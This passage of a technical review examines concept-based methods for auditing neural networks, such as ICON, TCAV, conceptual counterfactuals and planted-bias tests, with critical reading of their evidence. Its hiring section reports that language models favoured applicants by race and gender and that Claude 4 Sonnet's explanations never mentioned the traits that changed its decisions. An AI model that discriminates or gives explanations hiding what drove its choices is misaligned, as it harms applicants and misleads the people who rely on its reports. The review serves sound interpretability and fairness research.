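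Rane and colleagues first used simulated images, for which they could calculate the true shares. They trained 90 networks and used 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the images. They measured error as the share of total importance that a method assigned to the wrong concepts. ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they examined, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. For the network's final score, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

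ICON's advantage came largely from ignoring irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts increased from 0 to 0.6, linear probes assigned 8 to 12 times as much importance to the irrelevant ones, while ICON assigned at most 1.2 times as much. Part of the difference in error arose because Rane and colleagues defined true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which ICON estimates but probes and TCAV do not.

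Their experiment with skin images is more convincing because it doesn't depend on that definition. They inserted the dark circular edge of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each of the ten versions. The more often the lens appeared in training, the more the network relied on it. The network trained with the lens in 90% of the melanoma images was 7 percentage points more accurate on test images with the lens than on clean ones. Of the part of the final scores that ICON could explain, the share it attributed to the lens rose from about 0% to 43% across the networks.

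They then audited the network trained on images without a lens, using images in which lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. The correct value was always zero. ICON stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the share that the probe assigned to the lens rose to as much as 12%. In a similar test with a timestamp that was absent from every network's training data, ICON again stayed below 1%. TCAV gave about 9% with correlation-based directions and between 0.5% and 11% with classifier directions.

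The results for different layers explain why probes go wrong here. Early layers encoded the lens in every image that contained it, whether or not the network had learned to use it. This information faded before the final layers in the network trained without lenses, but persisted through to the class scores in a network trained with lenses in 40% of the melanoma images.

#### Brain scans

Rane and colleagues also audited two networks whose true behaviour nobody knew. One used brain scans to predict whether middle-aged and older people were binge drinkers, with 60% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed most of what it could explain in the final score to sex, and almost nothing more to binge drinking itself. A probe also ranked sex highly, but along with body mass index and several other concepts. When the researchers retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and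 binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's explanation, although the smaller training set may explain some of the fall.

The other network estimated people's age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its estimates to actual age and less than 1% to the 30 other concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. Both could plausibly correlate with age in a group that includes retired people.

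To decide between these accounts, the researchers took eight concepts that one or both methods had ranked highly and tested whether the estimates depended on each one after accounting for age and the other seven. They found a significant dependence for three, which were also ICON's top three after age: the date of the scan, reaction time in a card game, and how often people drank alcohol. They found no significant dependence for employment status, sex or household income, which only the probe had ranked highly.

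The unexplained 22% is a useful warning sign that TCAV and probes don't provide. It may come from a concept missing from the list or from one that the network represents in a way linear methods can't detect, and ICON doesn't distinguish between the two. Rane and colleagues stress that their method only observes the network and recommend following up with targeted tests. For an auditor with a long list of correlated concepts, ICON is a good way to choose which ones to inject or remove.

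### Race and gender in hiring decisions

An auditor can often measure a concept's influence on a language model by editing the text, then change the activations to find out how that influence arises. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did both with models that decided which job applicants to interview. They gave the models pairs of résumés that differed only in details, such as the name, that suggested whether the applicant was Black or white, or a man or a woman. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the groups.

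Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove such differences. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with short, simple prompts. They then kept the instructions against discrimination but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

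Under these conditions, all the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, whose weights are public, grew from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described the company Meta. With the same description, three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when they also had to be highly selective.

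Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible. They deleted these statements, but the gaps remained about as large.

The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either.

#### Neutralising the directions

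The researchers then turned to four models whose activations they could change: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. They obtained the directions from a separate set of invented decision scenarios, not from the résumés. For race, they proceeded as follows in every layer:

1. Average the activations over texts about Black people, and separately over texts about white people.
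2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by the standard deviation of that activation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Calculate the reading of each group's average along *u*, and take the midpoint *b* between the two.
4. While the model processes a résumé, set the reading at every position in the text to that midpoint:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h* − *b*)*u*

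They did the same for gender. If the average readings for the two groups are 3 and 1, every reading becomes 2, so the reading no longer distinguishes the groups. In preliminary tests, Gemma-2 and Mistral could also still give valid answers with the reading set to zero, but the Gemma-3 models could not.

With the readings at the midpoint, the gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the overall share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

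These figures are good evidence that the manipulation did not broadly disrupt the model. A damaged model might also treat everyone alike, for instance by rejecting all applicants, but it would not keep nearly the same acceptance rate and test results. Repeating the manipulation with random directions as a control would test this more directly.

It is less certain that the directions represent only race and gender, since an average difference also includes whatever tends to accompany them, such as income or neighbourhood. Karvonen and Marks have some evidence that race is involved. They removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and neutralising the same directions greatly reduced the gap. Neutralising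 them therefore also reduces bias when the text doesn't state race and the model has to infer it. But colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, as they acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't completely separate race from other traits that accompany it.

In the study, changing the name on a résumé measures how much the decision depends on what the name suggests, while neutralising a direction tests whether that influence passes through one particular part of the activations. If the gap had stayed at 11 points after this step, the model would still have been biased, but the auditor would have neutralised the wrong direction or only one of several.

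### When an effect is a bias

If changing activations along a concept direction moves the output more than suitable control interventions do, the output depends on something the direction represents, at least for the inputs tested. This dependence isn't necessarily a bias. Stripes, for example, strongly affect the prediction "zebra", and a classifier would be worse if they didn't.

Whether a network should rely on a concept can depend on the network's purpose. In the brain-scan data, sex correlated with binge drinking at 0.23, so someone who only wanted to predict who drinks heavily could reasonably use it. Rane and colleagues wanted to know whether binge drinking has a recognisable signature in the brain, and a network that mainly detects sex can't answer that question.

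Judging an effect can also take expert knowledge. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the mild form, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, the moderate form. The aneurysms are a sign of the disease, so their influence looks reasonable to a layperson. A doctor who saw the result said she would want the network to give them less weight for grade 1, and the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones.

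In the hiring study, the standard is that two applicants with the same qualifications should have the same chance of an interview, so a gap caused by a name is a bias whichever group it favours. Colleges are a harder case because an employer may legitimately care where an applicant studied, but not about the race that the college suggests, and one line of a résumé conveys both.

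## Using concepts to explain a misclassification

To explain why the network misclassified a particular photograph, an auditor needs more than a concept's average effect on a class. The auditor can look for a change in the activations that would produce the right answer. If adding stripes changes the prediction from "African hunting dog" to "zebra", the network may have failed to detect the stripes. Such changes are fairly easy to find, but there are often other explanations for why a change corrects the error.

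### Searching for a correction

Abid and colleagues search many concepts at once. The result, which they call a conceptual counterfactual explanation, describes in named concepts how the image would have to differ for the network to classify it correctly. The search uses a concept bank, a collection of concept directions for one layer of the network. Their bank includes objects such as mirrors, settings such as streets, textures such as metal, and image qualities such as blur. An auditor builds the bank once for each network and can then explain any number of errors, each in under 0.3 seconds on a single processor, without access to the training data.

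For each concept *i*, let *vᵢ* be its direction, scaled to length 1, and let *rᵢ* be the probe's reading, which is positive if the concept seems to be present. Let *mᵢ* be the highest reading among the probe's training examples. The altered activation vector is

*h*′ = *h* + *w*₁*m*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂*v*₂ + …

A weight *wᵢ* of 1 raises the reading by *mᵢ*, and a negative weight lowers it. The search adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

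loss(*h*′) + α(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …) + β‖*w*‖

The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The α term, a sparsity penalty, penalizes every unit of weight, so concepts that barely help end up with weights near zero and the explanation stays short. The β term discourages large weights overall and was ten times weaker in the experiments.

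The search must also respect validity limits, which rule out changes that make little sense for the image:

- If the network already registers a concept as present, the search can't add more of it.
- If a concept is absent, the search can't remove it.
- The search can raise an absent concept only to the highest reading in its training examples, so *wᵢ* can be at most (*mᵢ* − *rᵢ*) / *mᵢ*. A corresponding limit applies to removing a concept that is present.

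Suppose a network misclassifies a zebra standing in snow. The stripe reading is −0.5, so the network has missed the stripes, and the highest stripe reading in the training examples is 1.5. The snow reading is 1. The two directions are at right angles, so changing one reading leaves the other alone. The margin for the right class, which is its score minus that of the leading wrong class, is

2 × stripes + snow − 1 = 2 × (−0.5) + 1 − 1 = −1

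Adding 0.5 to the stripe reading brings the margin to 0, the boundary between the two answers. This takes a weight of 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, which is within the limit of (1.5 + 0.5) / 1.5, or four thirds. Adding 1 to the snow reading would also reach the boundary, but it would exceed the validity limit because the snow is already there.

The sparsity penalty isn't enough on its own. If the highest snow reading in the examples were 4, adding 1 would take a weight of only 0.25, and the penalty would favour snow over stripes.

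The search doesn't stop at the boundary, because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. If these are the only two classes and the margin is the difference between their raw scores, the settings that Abid and colleagues used would push the stripe reading to its limit of 1.5 and the margin to 3. The weights therefore rank the concepts, but they don't measure the smallest change that would correct the error. The limits apply to each concept separately, so when directions overlap, adding several concepts can still push a reading beyond its limit.

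Abid and colleagues illustrate the value of the limits with a model trained on photographs of dogs either near water or on a bed. A simpler version of the method, which tries each concept alone and ignores the limits, gave both water and bed as explanations for every example, including a dog that was already near water. With the limits in place, water ranked lower for that photograph. The demonstration uses only a few images and doesn't measure how often the limits help.

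### Twenty models with planted biases

To test the method, Abid and colleagues needed models whose biases they knew. They assembled 20 training sets, each with five kinds of animal, in which one class always appeared with the same concept. In one set every dog was in snow, and in another every cat was with a keyboard. For each set, they trained the last layer of a pretrained ResNet18 on 750 images, then checked that the model had learned the bias. Averaged over the 20 models, accuracy was 82% on images with the concept and 50% on those without it. The largest drop, from 76% to 12%, was for the model trained on dogs in snow.

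For each model, they took 50 misclassified images of the affected class that lacked its companion and recorded where the companion ranked among the suggested concepts.

| Method | Companion in the top three | Average of the median ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| One concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| Full search on a control model with no planted bias | 0.04 | 32.3 |
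| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |
| Slope along the concept direction for a single image | 0.003 | 76.5 |

The method clearly finds planted biases of this kind, but some of the comparisons are less informative than they look. The published code for CoCoX did not include the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues wrote their own version, chose its settings and changed parts of it. The slope in the last row comes from TCAV, which describes whole classes rather than single images.

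Most of the full search's lead over the simpler version also comes from one model. For dogs photographed with chairs, the full search put the chair in the top three 98% of the time, compared with 36% for the simpler version. Without that model, both averages round to 0.94.

The control results vary widely. For 17 of the 20 companions, the companion never appeared in the top three for the control model. But for birds without water, the method suggested water in 66% of errors even though nobody had planted that bias, and for dogs without horses it suggested horses in 50%. The detailed control results average about 0.07, not the 0.04 in the summary. The control model may have learned a link between birds and water from ordinary photographs, or the method may suggest water for birds in general. Either way, the 96% for birds and water in the biased model is much weaker evidence than the 100% for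 dogs and snow, where the control figure was zero.

The test also favoured the method because Abid and colleagues trained only the last layer and searched for corrections in the activations that feed directly into it. The planted bias was therefore in how one linear layer weighted concepts that the rest of the network already represented. A bias that arises in an earlier layer, for example because the network never learned to detect stripes against snow, could be harder to find.

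Real biases are seldom as complete as "every dog in snow". When the researchers weakened the correlation, the method still found the correlated concept in most of the 20 cases once about 20% of the class's training images contained it. They also ran the search on a batch of errors at once, with one shared set of weights, which gives a single explanation of what the errors have in common.

In another experiment, they took a photograph of a green Granny Smith apple that an image network classified correctly and gradually turned it grey until the network got it wrong. As the probability of "Granny Smith" fell, the score for greenness rose, and the same pattern held on average over 25 photographs. This experiment is closer to what an auditor needs than the planted biases are, because the lost colour is known to have caused these particular errors.

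### When the bank lacks the right concept

An auditor can't include every concept that might matter. To simulate this, Abid and colleagues deleted the planted companion from the bank and ran the search again on 50 errors per model. For some of the models, the table shows the five concepts with the best average rank.

| Bias | Top suggestions without the true concept |
|---|---|
| Dogs on beds | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
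| Cats on grass | tree, mouth, field, path, blind |
| Dogs in snow | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Elephants near buildings | horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

Abid and colleagues conclude that the suggestions usually hint at the missing concept. An auditor could probably guess "bed" from the first list. "Snow" is much harder to guess from mountains, cars and headlights, and the elephant list seems to suggest mostly other animals. The hints look clearer to a reader who already knows the missing concept.

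More seriously, the search always produces a ranking, even when the true concept is missing, and the ranking doesn't show the omission. An auditor who sees "mountain" ranked first might conclude that the model depends on mountains. One precaution is to collect new photographs that contain the suggested concept without the things likely to appear with it, such as photographs of dogs on bare mountains, and check whether the model classifies them correctly.

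### Skin conditions and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues then applied the method to two medical models that had no deliberately planted bias. The first assigns skin photographs to one of 114 conditions, with 20% accuracy. They added eight concepts to the bank, including dark skin, visible hair, blur and zoom. For allergic contact dermatitis, the data contained 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate types and 24 of dark types. The model misclassified 24 test images of dark skin with this condition, and for 23 of them the method ranked "dark skin" among the three concepts whose removal would help most.

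The second model detects pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its training images all showed the chest from the front or back. The researchers tested it on images from another hospital, some of which were taken from the side. In all 150 misclassified side views they sampled, the method ranked "lateral view" as the concept whose removal would help most.

Both explanations make sense, and a dermatologist and a cardiologist supported them, but they need a comparison. The skin model gets about 80% of images wrong, so many of its errors on dark skin might have occurred on light skin too. It would help to know how often "dark skin" ranks just as high for conditions with balanced training data. For the X-rays, a natural control is a model trained on side views too.

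In a model with only two answers, like the X-ray model, removing a concept pushes every image towards the same answer if the search works just before a linear last step, as it does in most of these experiments. Removing the concept can then correct missed cases or false alarms, but not both. Abid and colleagues do not report which of these the 150 X-ray errors were. If the model gives one answer too often on side views, the auditor would want to know that as well.

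*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a visual tool for examining repeated errors, measures inequality in the training data separately from a concept's role in the errors. It compares how strongly the training images of two classes resemble a concept, then calculates how sensitive the wrong predictions are to that concept. It also distinguishes a pattern missing from a class, such as black cats, from a misleading one, such as grass that appears mainly with dogs. The shortage of dark skin in the dermatology data is mainly a missing pattern, so the remedy may be more photographs of dark skin, whether or not removing "dark skin" from the activations corrects the existing errors.

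The method also sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan" for skin photographs, perhaps because the directions for these concepts resemble those of relevant textures that are missing from the concept bank. Abid and colleagues say that a practitioner can easily discard such suggestions, but someone who keeps only the plausible ones will tend to find the causes they already expected.

### Correcting errors by injection

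An auditor who suspects that a concept is involved in an error can inject the concept and see whether the error disappears. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did this with their network for type A trains. They collected the false negatives (type A trains the network had failed to recognise) and used probes to find those in which the network had missed a concept that was present.

When the network had missed a reinforced car, injecting that concept corrected the answer in 96.1% of cases. For missed passenger cars, injecting the concept corrected 98.7%. The paper doesn't report how many trains these percentages cover, and the network makes few errors.

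This design explains the individual errors well. The car was there according to the labels, the probe results indicate that the network had not detected it, and injecting the concept is enough to correct the answer. The earlier injection tests also help rule out a general push towards "type A", because adding either concept rarely changed the answer when it should not have.

They next tried MobileNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and randomly chose one class, the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed. They defined the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" with 98 photographs in which the face was central and fully visible. To check that the face mattered, they covered it in the validation images, then injected the concept into 109 units.

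| Images | Ridgeback ranked first | Ridgeback in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 100% |
| Face covered | 36% | 64% |
| Face covered, concept injected | 64% | 88% |

The injection recovered most of the accuracy the network had lost, raising it from 36% to 64%. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so this is a gain of 14 images.

The same injection corrected the classification of 48% of 329 ridgeback photographs in which the network had ranked another class first. It succeeded on 27 (71.1%) of the 38 photographs for which "ridgeback" was not in the top five. The second figure probably includes any photograph for which "ridgeback" entered the top five, since a higher success rate on harder photographs would otherwise be surprising.

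These experiments can't show that the network had failed to detect the face. All 98 photographs that define the concept show ridgebacks, so the units that separate them from other images may respond to the coat, the build or the breed as a whole. Injecting the "face" could then be nearly the same as injecting the class. That would also improve accuracy on the covered photographs, because injecting the class helps no matter what the photograph lacks. A better set of examples would contrast ridgebacks with visible faces against ridgebacks with hidden faces, so that the breed could not separate the two groups.

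### From a correction to a cause

Aspirin brings down a fever, but a lack of aspirin did not cause it. In the same way, adding a concept may correct an error that has a different cause. The invented zebra classifier from the beginning answers "zebra" when

2 × stripes + 2 × dry grass − 2.5

is above zero. Suppose it misclassifies a clearly striped zebra standing in patchy grass. It correctly scores the grass at 0.6 but scores the stripes at only 0.5, for a total of −0.3. Raising the stripe score to 1 gives 0.7, and raising the grass score to 1 gives 0.5. Either change corrects the answer, but only the stripe score was wrong.

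The auditor should therefore compare each reading with the photograph. If the reading is wrong and setting it to its true value corrects the answer, the misreading is a good explanation. If the reading is right but changing it corrects the answer, the problem is how the network uses the concept. An example is a dog misclassified because the photograph has no snow. The network correctly detects that there is no snow, but its answer should not depend on snow.

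A conceptual counterfactual doesn't make this distinction. "Add stripes" and "add snow" look the same in its output, and its validity limits depend on the network's readings rather than on what the photograph shows. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite do make the distinction for the trains, because they select errors in which the reading contradicts the label.

According to Abid and colleagues, the elephant model from the planted-bias test was 82% accurate on images with buildings and 72% accurate on images without them, so its error rate rose from 18% to 28%. If the 18% reflects difficulties that have nothing to do with buildings, only about a third of the errors on images without buildings are due to the missing building, though this is a rough estimate because the samples are small. Yet the method put "building" in the top three for all 50 errors. A model that gives buildings too much weight will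 respond to an added building whatever caused the error, so the method correctly identified the model's bias but not necessarily the cause of each error.

Two base rates would make a correction easier to interpret.

An audit should measure how often unrelated concepts correct the error, because many misclassified images lie close to the decision boundary, where almost any shift toward the correct class changes the prediction. If injecting stripes corrects 80% of misclassified zebras but injecting unrelated concepts corrects 75%, stripes in particular explain little of the improvement. Abid and colleagues report the rank of the planted concept, but not how many other concepts in the bank would also have corrected each error. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite don't report injecting unrelated concepts into the misclassified images of trains or ridgebacks.

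An audit should also measure how often the same injection makes correct answers wrong. For the ridgebacks, this means injecting the "face" into correctly classified photographs of other breeds. If half of the Labradors are then classified as ridgebacks, correcting 48% of the errors is not evidence that the network had missed the faces. The audit should also inject the concept into correctly classified images that already contain it, where the answers should stay the same.

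The second rate matters even more if someone wants to apply the injection to every image as a quick fix. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong. Correcting half of the errors adds 25 correct answers, but spoiling 4% of the 950 existing correct answers removes 38.

### Necessary and sufficient concepts

Even with good controls, testing one concept at a time can miss an explanation that involves several. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for two kinds of minimal concept sets, meaning sets from which no concept can go without spoiling the result:

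- An abductive set is sufficient to keep the network's answer. The answer stays the same when the auditor keeps these concepts and erases all the others.
- A contrastive set is sufficient to change the answer when the auditor erases these concepts and keeps all the others.

A concept is necessary by itself if it alone forms a contrastive set. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a truck as "car", which it does whenever it detects "van", or both "wheels" and "road". Here it detects all three. The abductive sets are {van} and {wheels, road}, and the contrastive sets are {van, wheels} and {van, road}. Erasing any one concept doesn't change the answer, so no single concept is necessary, and an auditor who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

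When a network misclassifies an input, an abductive set contains concepts that are together enough to keep the wrong prediction. A contrastive set contains concepts whose erasure would change the prediction, but not necessarily to the correct label. For example, if a truck is misclassified as a car, erasing "van" and "wheels" may change the prediction to "ship". The auditor still has to check whether the new prediction is "truck", whereas conceptual counterfactuals are designed to produce the correct label.

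Canizales and colleagues obtain their concept directions without labelled images. They put each concept's name into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a taxi", and average the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces for them. A linear map translates the other network's activations into CLIP's space, and a second map translates the altered activations back. They tried three erasure methods, including one of their own, which sets the chosen readings to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and LEACE, which removes whatever a linear probe could use to detect the concept.

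The table shows the contrastive sets that applied to the largest share of images in three groups of errors. Each set contains a single concept.

| Error | Their own erasure method | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks not recognised as trucks | taxi 55%, whip 48% | civic 75%, taxi 70%, van 65% |
| Deer classified as cars | wild, lion, pasture, extinct, 80% each | traffic, parking, van, bus, 100% each |
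| Lakes classified as pasture | sea 100%, ocean 99%, fog 98% | smoke, comet, dust, ocean, sea, 100% each |

The truck results are plausible, since a truck that looks like a taxi or a van could well be mistaken for a car, and "civic" presumably refers to the Honda. For the deer, the two erasure methods give conflicting explanations. With LEACE, the error seems to depend on traffic and parked vehicles. With the other method, erasing concepts that seem to favour "deer" stops the network from predicting "car". The percentages are multiples of 20, so this group may contain only five images.

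The lake images show why base rates are needed. Erasing "comet" removed the wrong answer for every image, but comets can hardly explain why a satellite photograph of a lake looks like pasture. If erasing nearly any concept changes the answer, it is not informative that erasing "sea" does. The network used for deer and lakes was a VGG19, for which the translation to and from CLIP's space worked least well. Canizales and colleagues suggest that this may account for some of the implausible explanations for that network.

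The number of sets is another problem. Depending on the search and erasure methods, a misclassified truck had about 29 to 614 abductive sets on average, and a misclassified lake could have more than 10,000. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets that recur across many images with the same error. Ten or fewer sets were usually enough to cover every image in a group. Some common sets were still strange, such as smoke, rat and duck for bodies of water that CLIP classified as forest.

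The abductive sets also depend on an assumption called monotonicity. To prove that a set is sufficient, one would have to keep it and try every combination of the other concepts, which is impossible with hundreds of them. Canizales and colleagues instead erase all the others at once and assume that restoring some of them would never change the answer. Their checks suggest that many of the sets are sufficient only while the other concepts are missing. When they restored up to ten random concepts, the answer stayed the same in 99% of checks for the lakes, but in only 65% for the misclassified trucks and 53% for rivers classified as cropland.

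They prove that the definition of a minimal contrastive set doesn't need the monotonicity assumption. But one of their faster searches shortens a set by dropping one concept at a time, and without monotonicity it can stop before reaching the smallest version.

Finally, Canizales and colleagues checked whether contrastive sets found in the activations also apply to the images. They took correctly classified photographs of ships, deer, cars and frogs, and used an image generator to remove the concepts in a contrastive set, such as the sea and the freight around a ship. The classification stayed the same in 96% of the edited images, and the activations still indicated the removed concepts. The researchers think the network infers these concepts from the context, for example the sea from the ship. A classification can therefore require a concept in the activations without requiring the object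 in the photograph, so an auditor who attributes an error to "sea" should say which they mean.

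## Finding a bias that nobody has named in advance

All the tests described so far examine concepts that the auditor has chosen, but someone who receives a finished model usually doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it. An auditor can use TCAV to measure how strongly a hospital's tag on an X-ray influences a diagnosis, but only after thinking of the tag and collecting images that show it. A long list of concepts helps only if it includes the right one, and the search by Abid and colleagues returned a ranking even when the true concept was missing from the bank.

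### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a bias to someone who doesn't already know of it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from children's hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a bias by adding a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They count the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as a non-visible one.

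They then checked that each network had learned the bias. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the affected class, and added the signal. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to that class. For example, if the network classifies 180 of 200 such X-rays as "pre-puberty" once the tag is added, the score is 0.9. They counted a model as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The experiments therefore cover only strong biases, and weaker ones would presumably be harder to find.

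Three measures compare the explanations of biased and normal models:

- **Known signal.** For images with the signal, how closely do the biased model's explanations match an ideal explanation that points only to the signal?
- **Unknown signal.** For images without the signal, how similar are the explanations of the biased and the normal model? If they are very similar, nothing in them would alert an auditor who has only ordinary images.
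- **False alarm.** For images with the signal, how similar are the normal model's explanations to the biased model's? If they are very similar, an auditor may suspect a model that ignores the signal.

Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV for the concept tests. A radiologist labelled the parts of the hand that doctors inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The researchers calculated scores for these concepts and for the planted signals, then compared sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

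Testing for the planted signal itself detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. The scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between the biased and normal models for any of the three signals. With so few concepts, this doesn't prove that the scores were the same. But there is little reason to expect a difference, because TCAV tests each concept separately, and a network can start to rely on a tag without becoming more or less sensitive to the wrist.

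Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer. Their evidence for TCAV is hard to interpret because they report no significant difference on the false-alarm measure. By their own definition, this would mean that normal and biased models look alike, but they take it to mean that the normal models showed no reliance on the signals.

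The evidence against heatmaps is clearer. On hand X-rays with the tag, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal heatmap, where 1 means identical, was 0.65 to 0.81 for the biased model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal model, although the normal model ignored the tag. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be confident that the network relies on it.

### What 200 participants noticed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a heatmap, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious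 signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the biased model, and only when the signal was visible. The warning may have mattered less than this suggests, because with TCAV scores the biased model's median rating was one point below the normal model's whether or not participants were warned. But without a warning, the biased model's median was still 3, the middle of the scale, which would stop almost no one from using it.

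TCAV depends on prior knowledge because the auditor must choose to test the tag, collect images that contain it, and measure its effect on the class it accompanies. The result is then easy to read, since a high score appears next to the word "tag", whereas someone looking at a heatmap has to notice the highlighted area and work out what it means. If nobody thinks to test the tag, the scores for other concepts do not show that a concept is missing. For the blur, even testing the right concept did not help.

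### Information that people may not be able to see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the three measures are hard to interpret. When they tested the measures on artificial heatmaps for simple drawings of shapes, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965. The measures also use different scales for different kinds of explanation, so they can't be used to tell which kind is best.

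Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 networks on images in which an artifact accompanies one class, and 100 on clean images.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and label each explanation "biased" or "clean".
3. Train the second classifier to predict this label from a single explanation.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

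The Explainer Divergence Score is the second classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cardozo and colleagues used two datasets of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artifacts: a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the range across the three artifacts.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
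| Influential training images | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

Concept extraction, which reads a list of concepts from a network's activations, did worst overall. It was useful mainly for images that contained the artifact. For images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the affected class, its scores were 0.56 to 0.65. This is slightly better than guessing, which suggests that a planted bias can change how a network represents concepts in unrelated images.

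These results are good evidence that explanations of ordinary images can contain traces of a bias. They don't contradict the study with 200 participants, because the second classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled as biased or unbiased, and all the biased ones had the same artifact as those in the test. An auditor typically has one network, no labelled examples of biased ones, and no idea what the artifact looks like. A test closer to the auditor's situation would train the second classifier on networks where the artifact is a square and test it on networks where the artifact is a stripe.

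Cardozo and colleagues did not test human participants. Many of the heatmaps from 3dshapes seemed to them to show nothing a person could use, although the second classifier identified the biased networks almost perfectly. Better explanations might make traces of bias visible, but people would still have to be able to recognise them.

### Concepts proposed from a network's errors

More recent methods generate the list of suspects themselves. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search for concepts that a network would add or remove to correct its mistakes. They need access to the network's activations and gradients, and a separate set of images with ordinary class labels. Nobody has to label the backgrounds or other possible biases. For each class, the method works as follows:

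1. **Collect patches.** Take the images that the network assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and record the activations for each patch in the layer just before the final classification.
2. **Find concepts.** Approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few shared vectors, *a* ≈ *u*₁*w*₁ + *u*₂*w*₂ + …, in which no number may be negative. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each *w* is a candidate concept, and each *u* says how much of it a patch contains. A person can interpret a concept by looking at the patches that contain most of it.
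3. **Collect errors.** Find the false negatives, which belong to the class but received another label, and the false positives, which received this label wrongly.
4. **Take a corrective step.** For each error, use the gradient to change the activations in the direction that makes the right answer more likely: *a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*, where *L* is the network's loss and *d* the size of the step. Replace any negative activations to keep the vector valid.
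5. **Compare.** Break down *a* and *a*′ into the same concepts, and note which concepts the step switched on or off. A concept counts as on if its *u* is above zero.
6. **Score.** For the false negatives, subtract the number of times the step switched the concept off from the number of times it switched it on, and divide by the number of false negatives. For the false positives, do the opposite. The bias score is the average of the two results.

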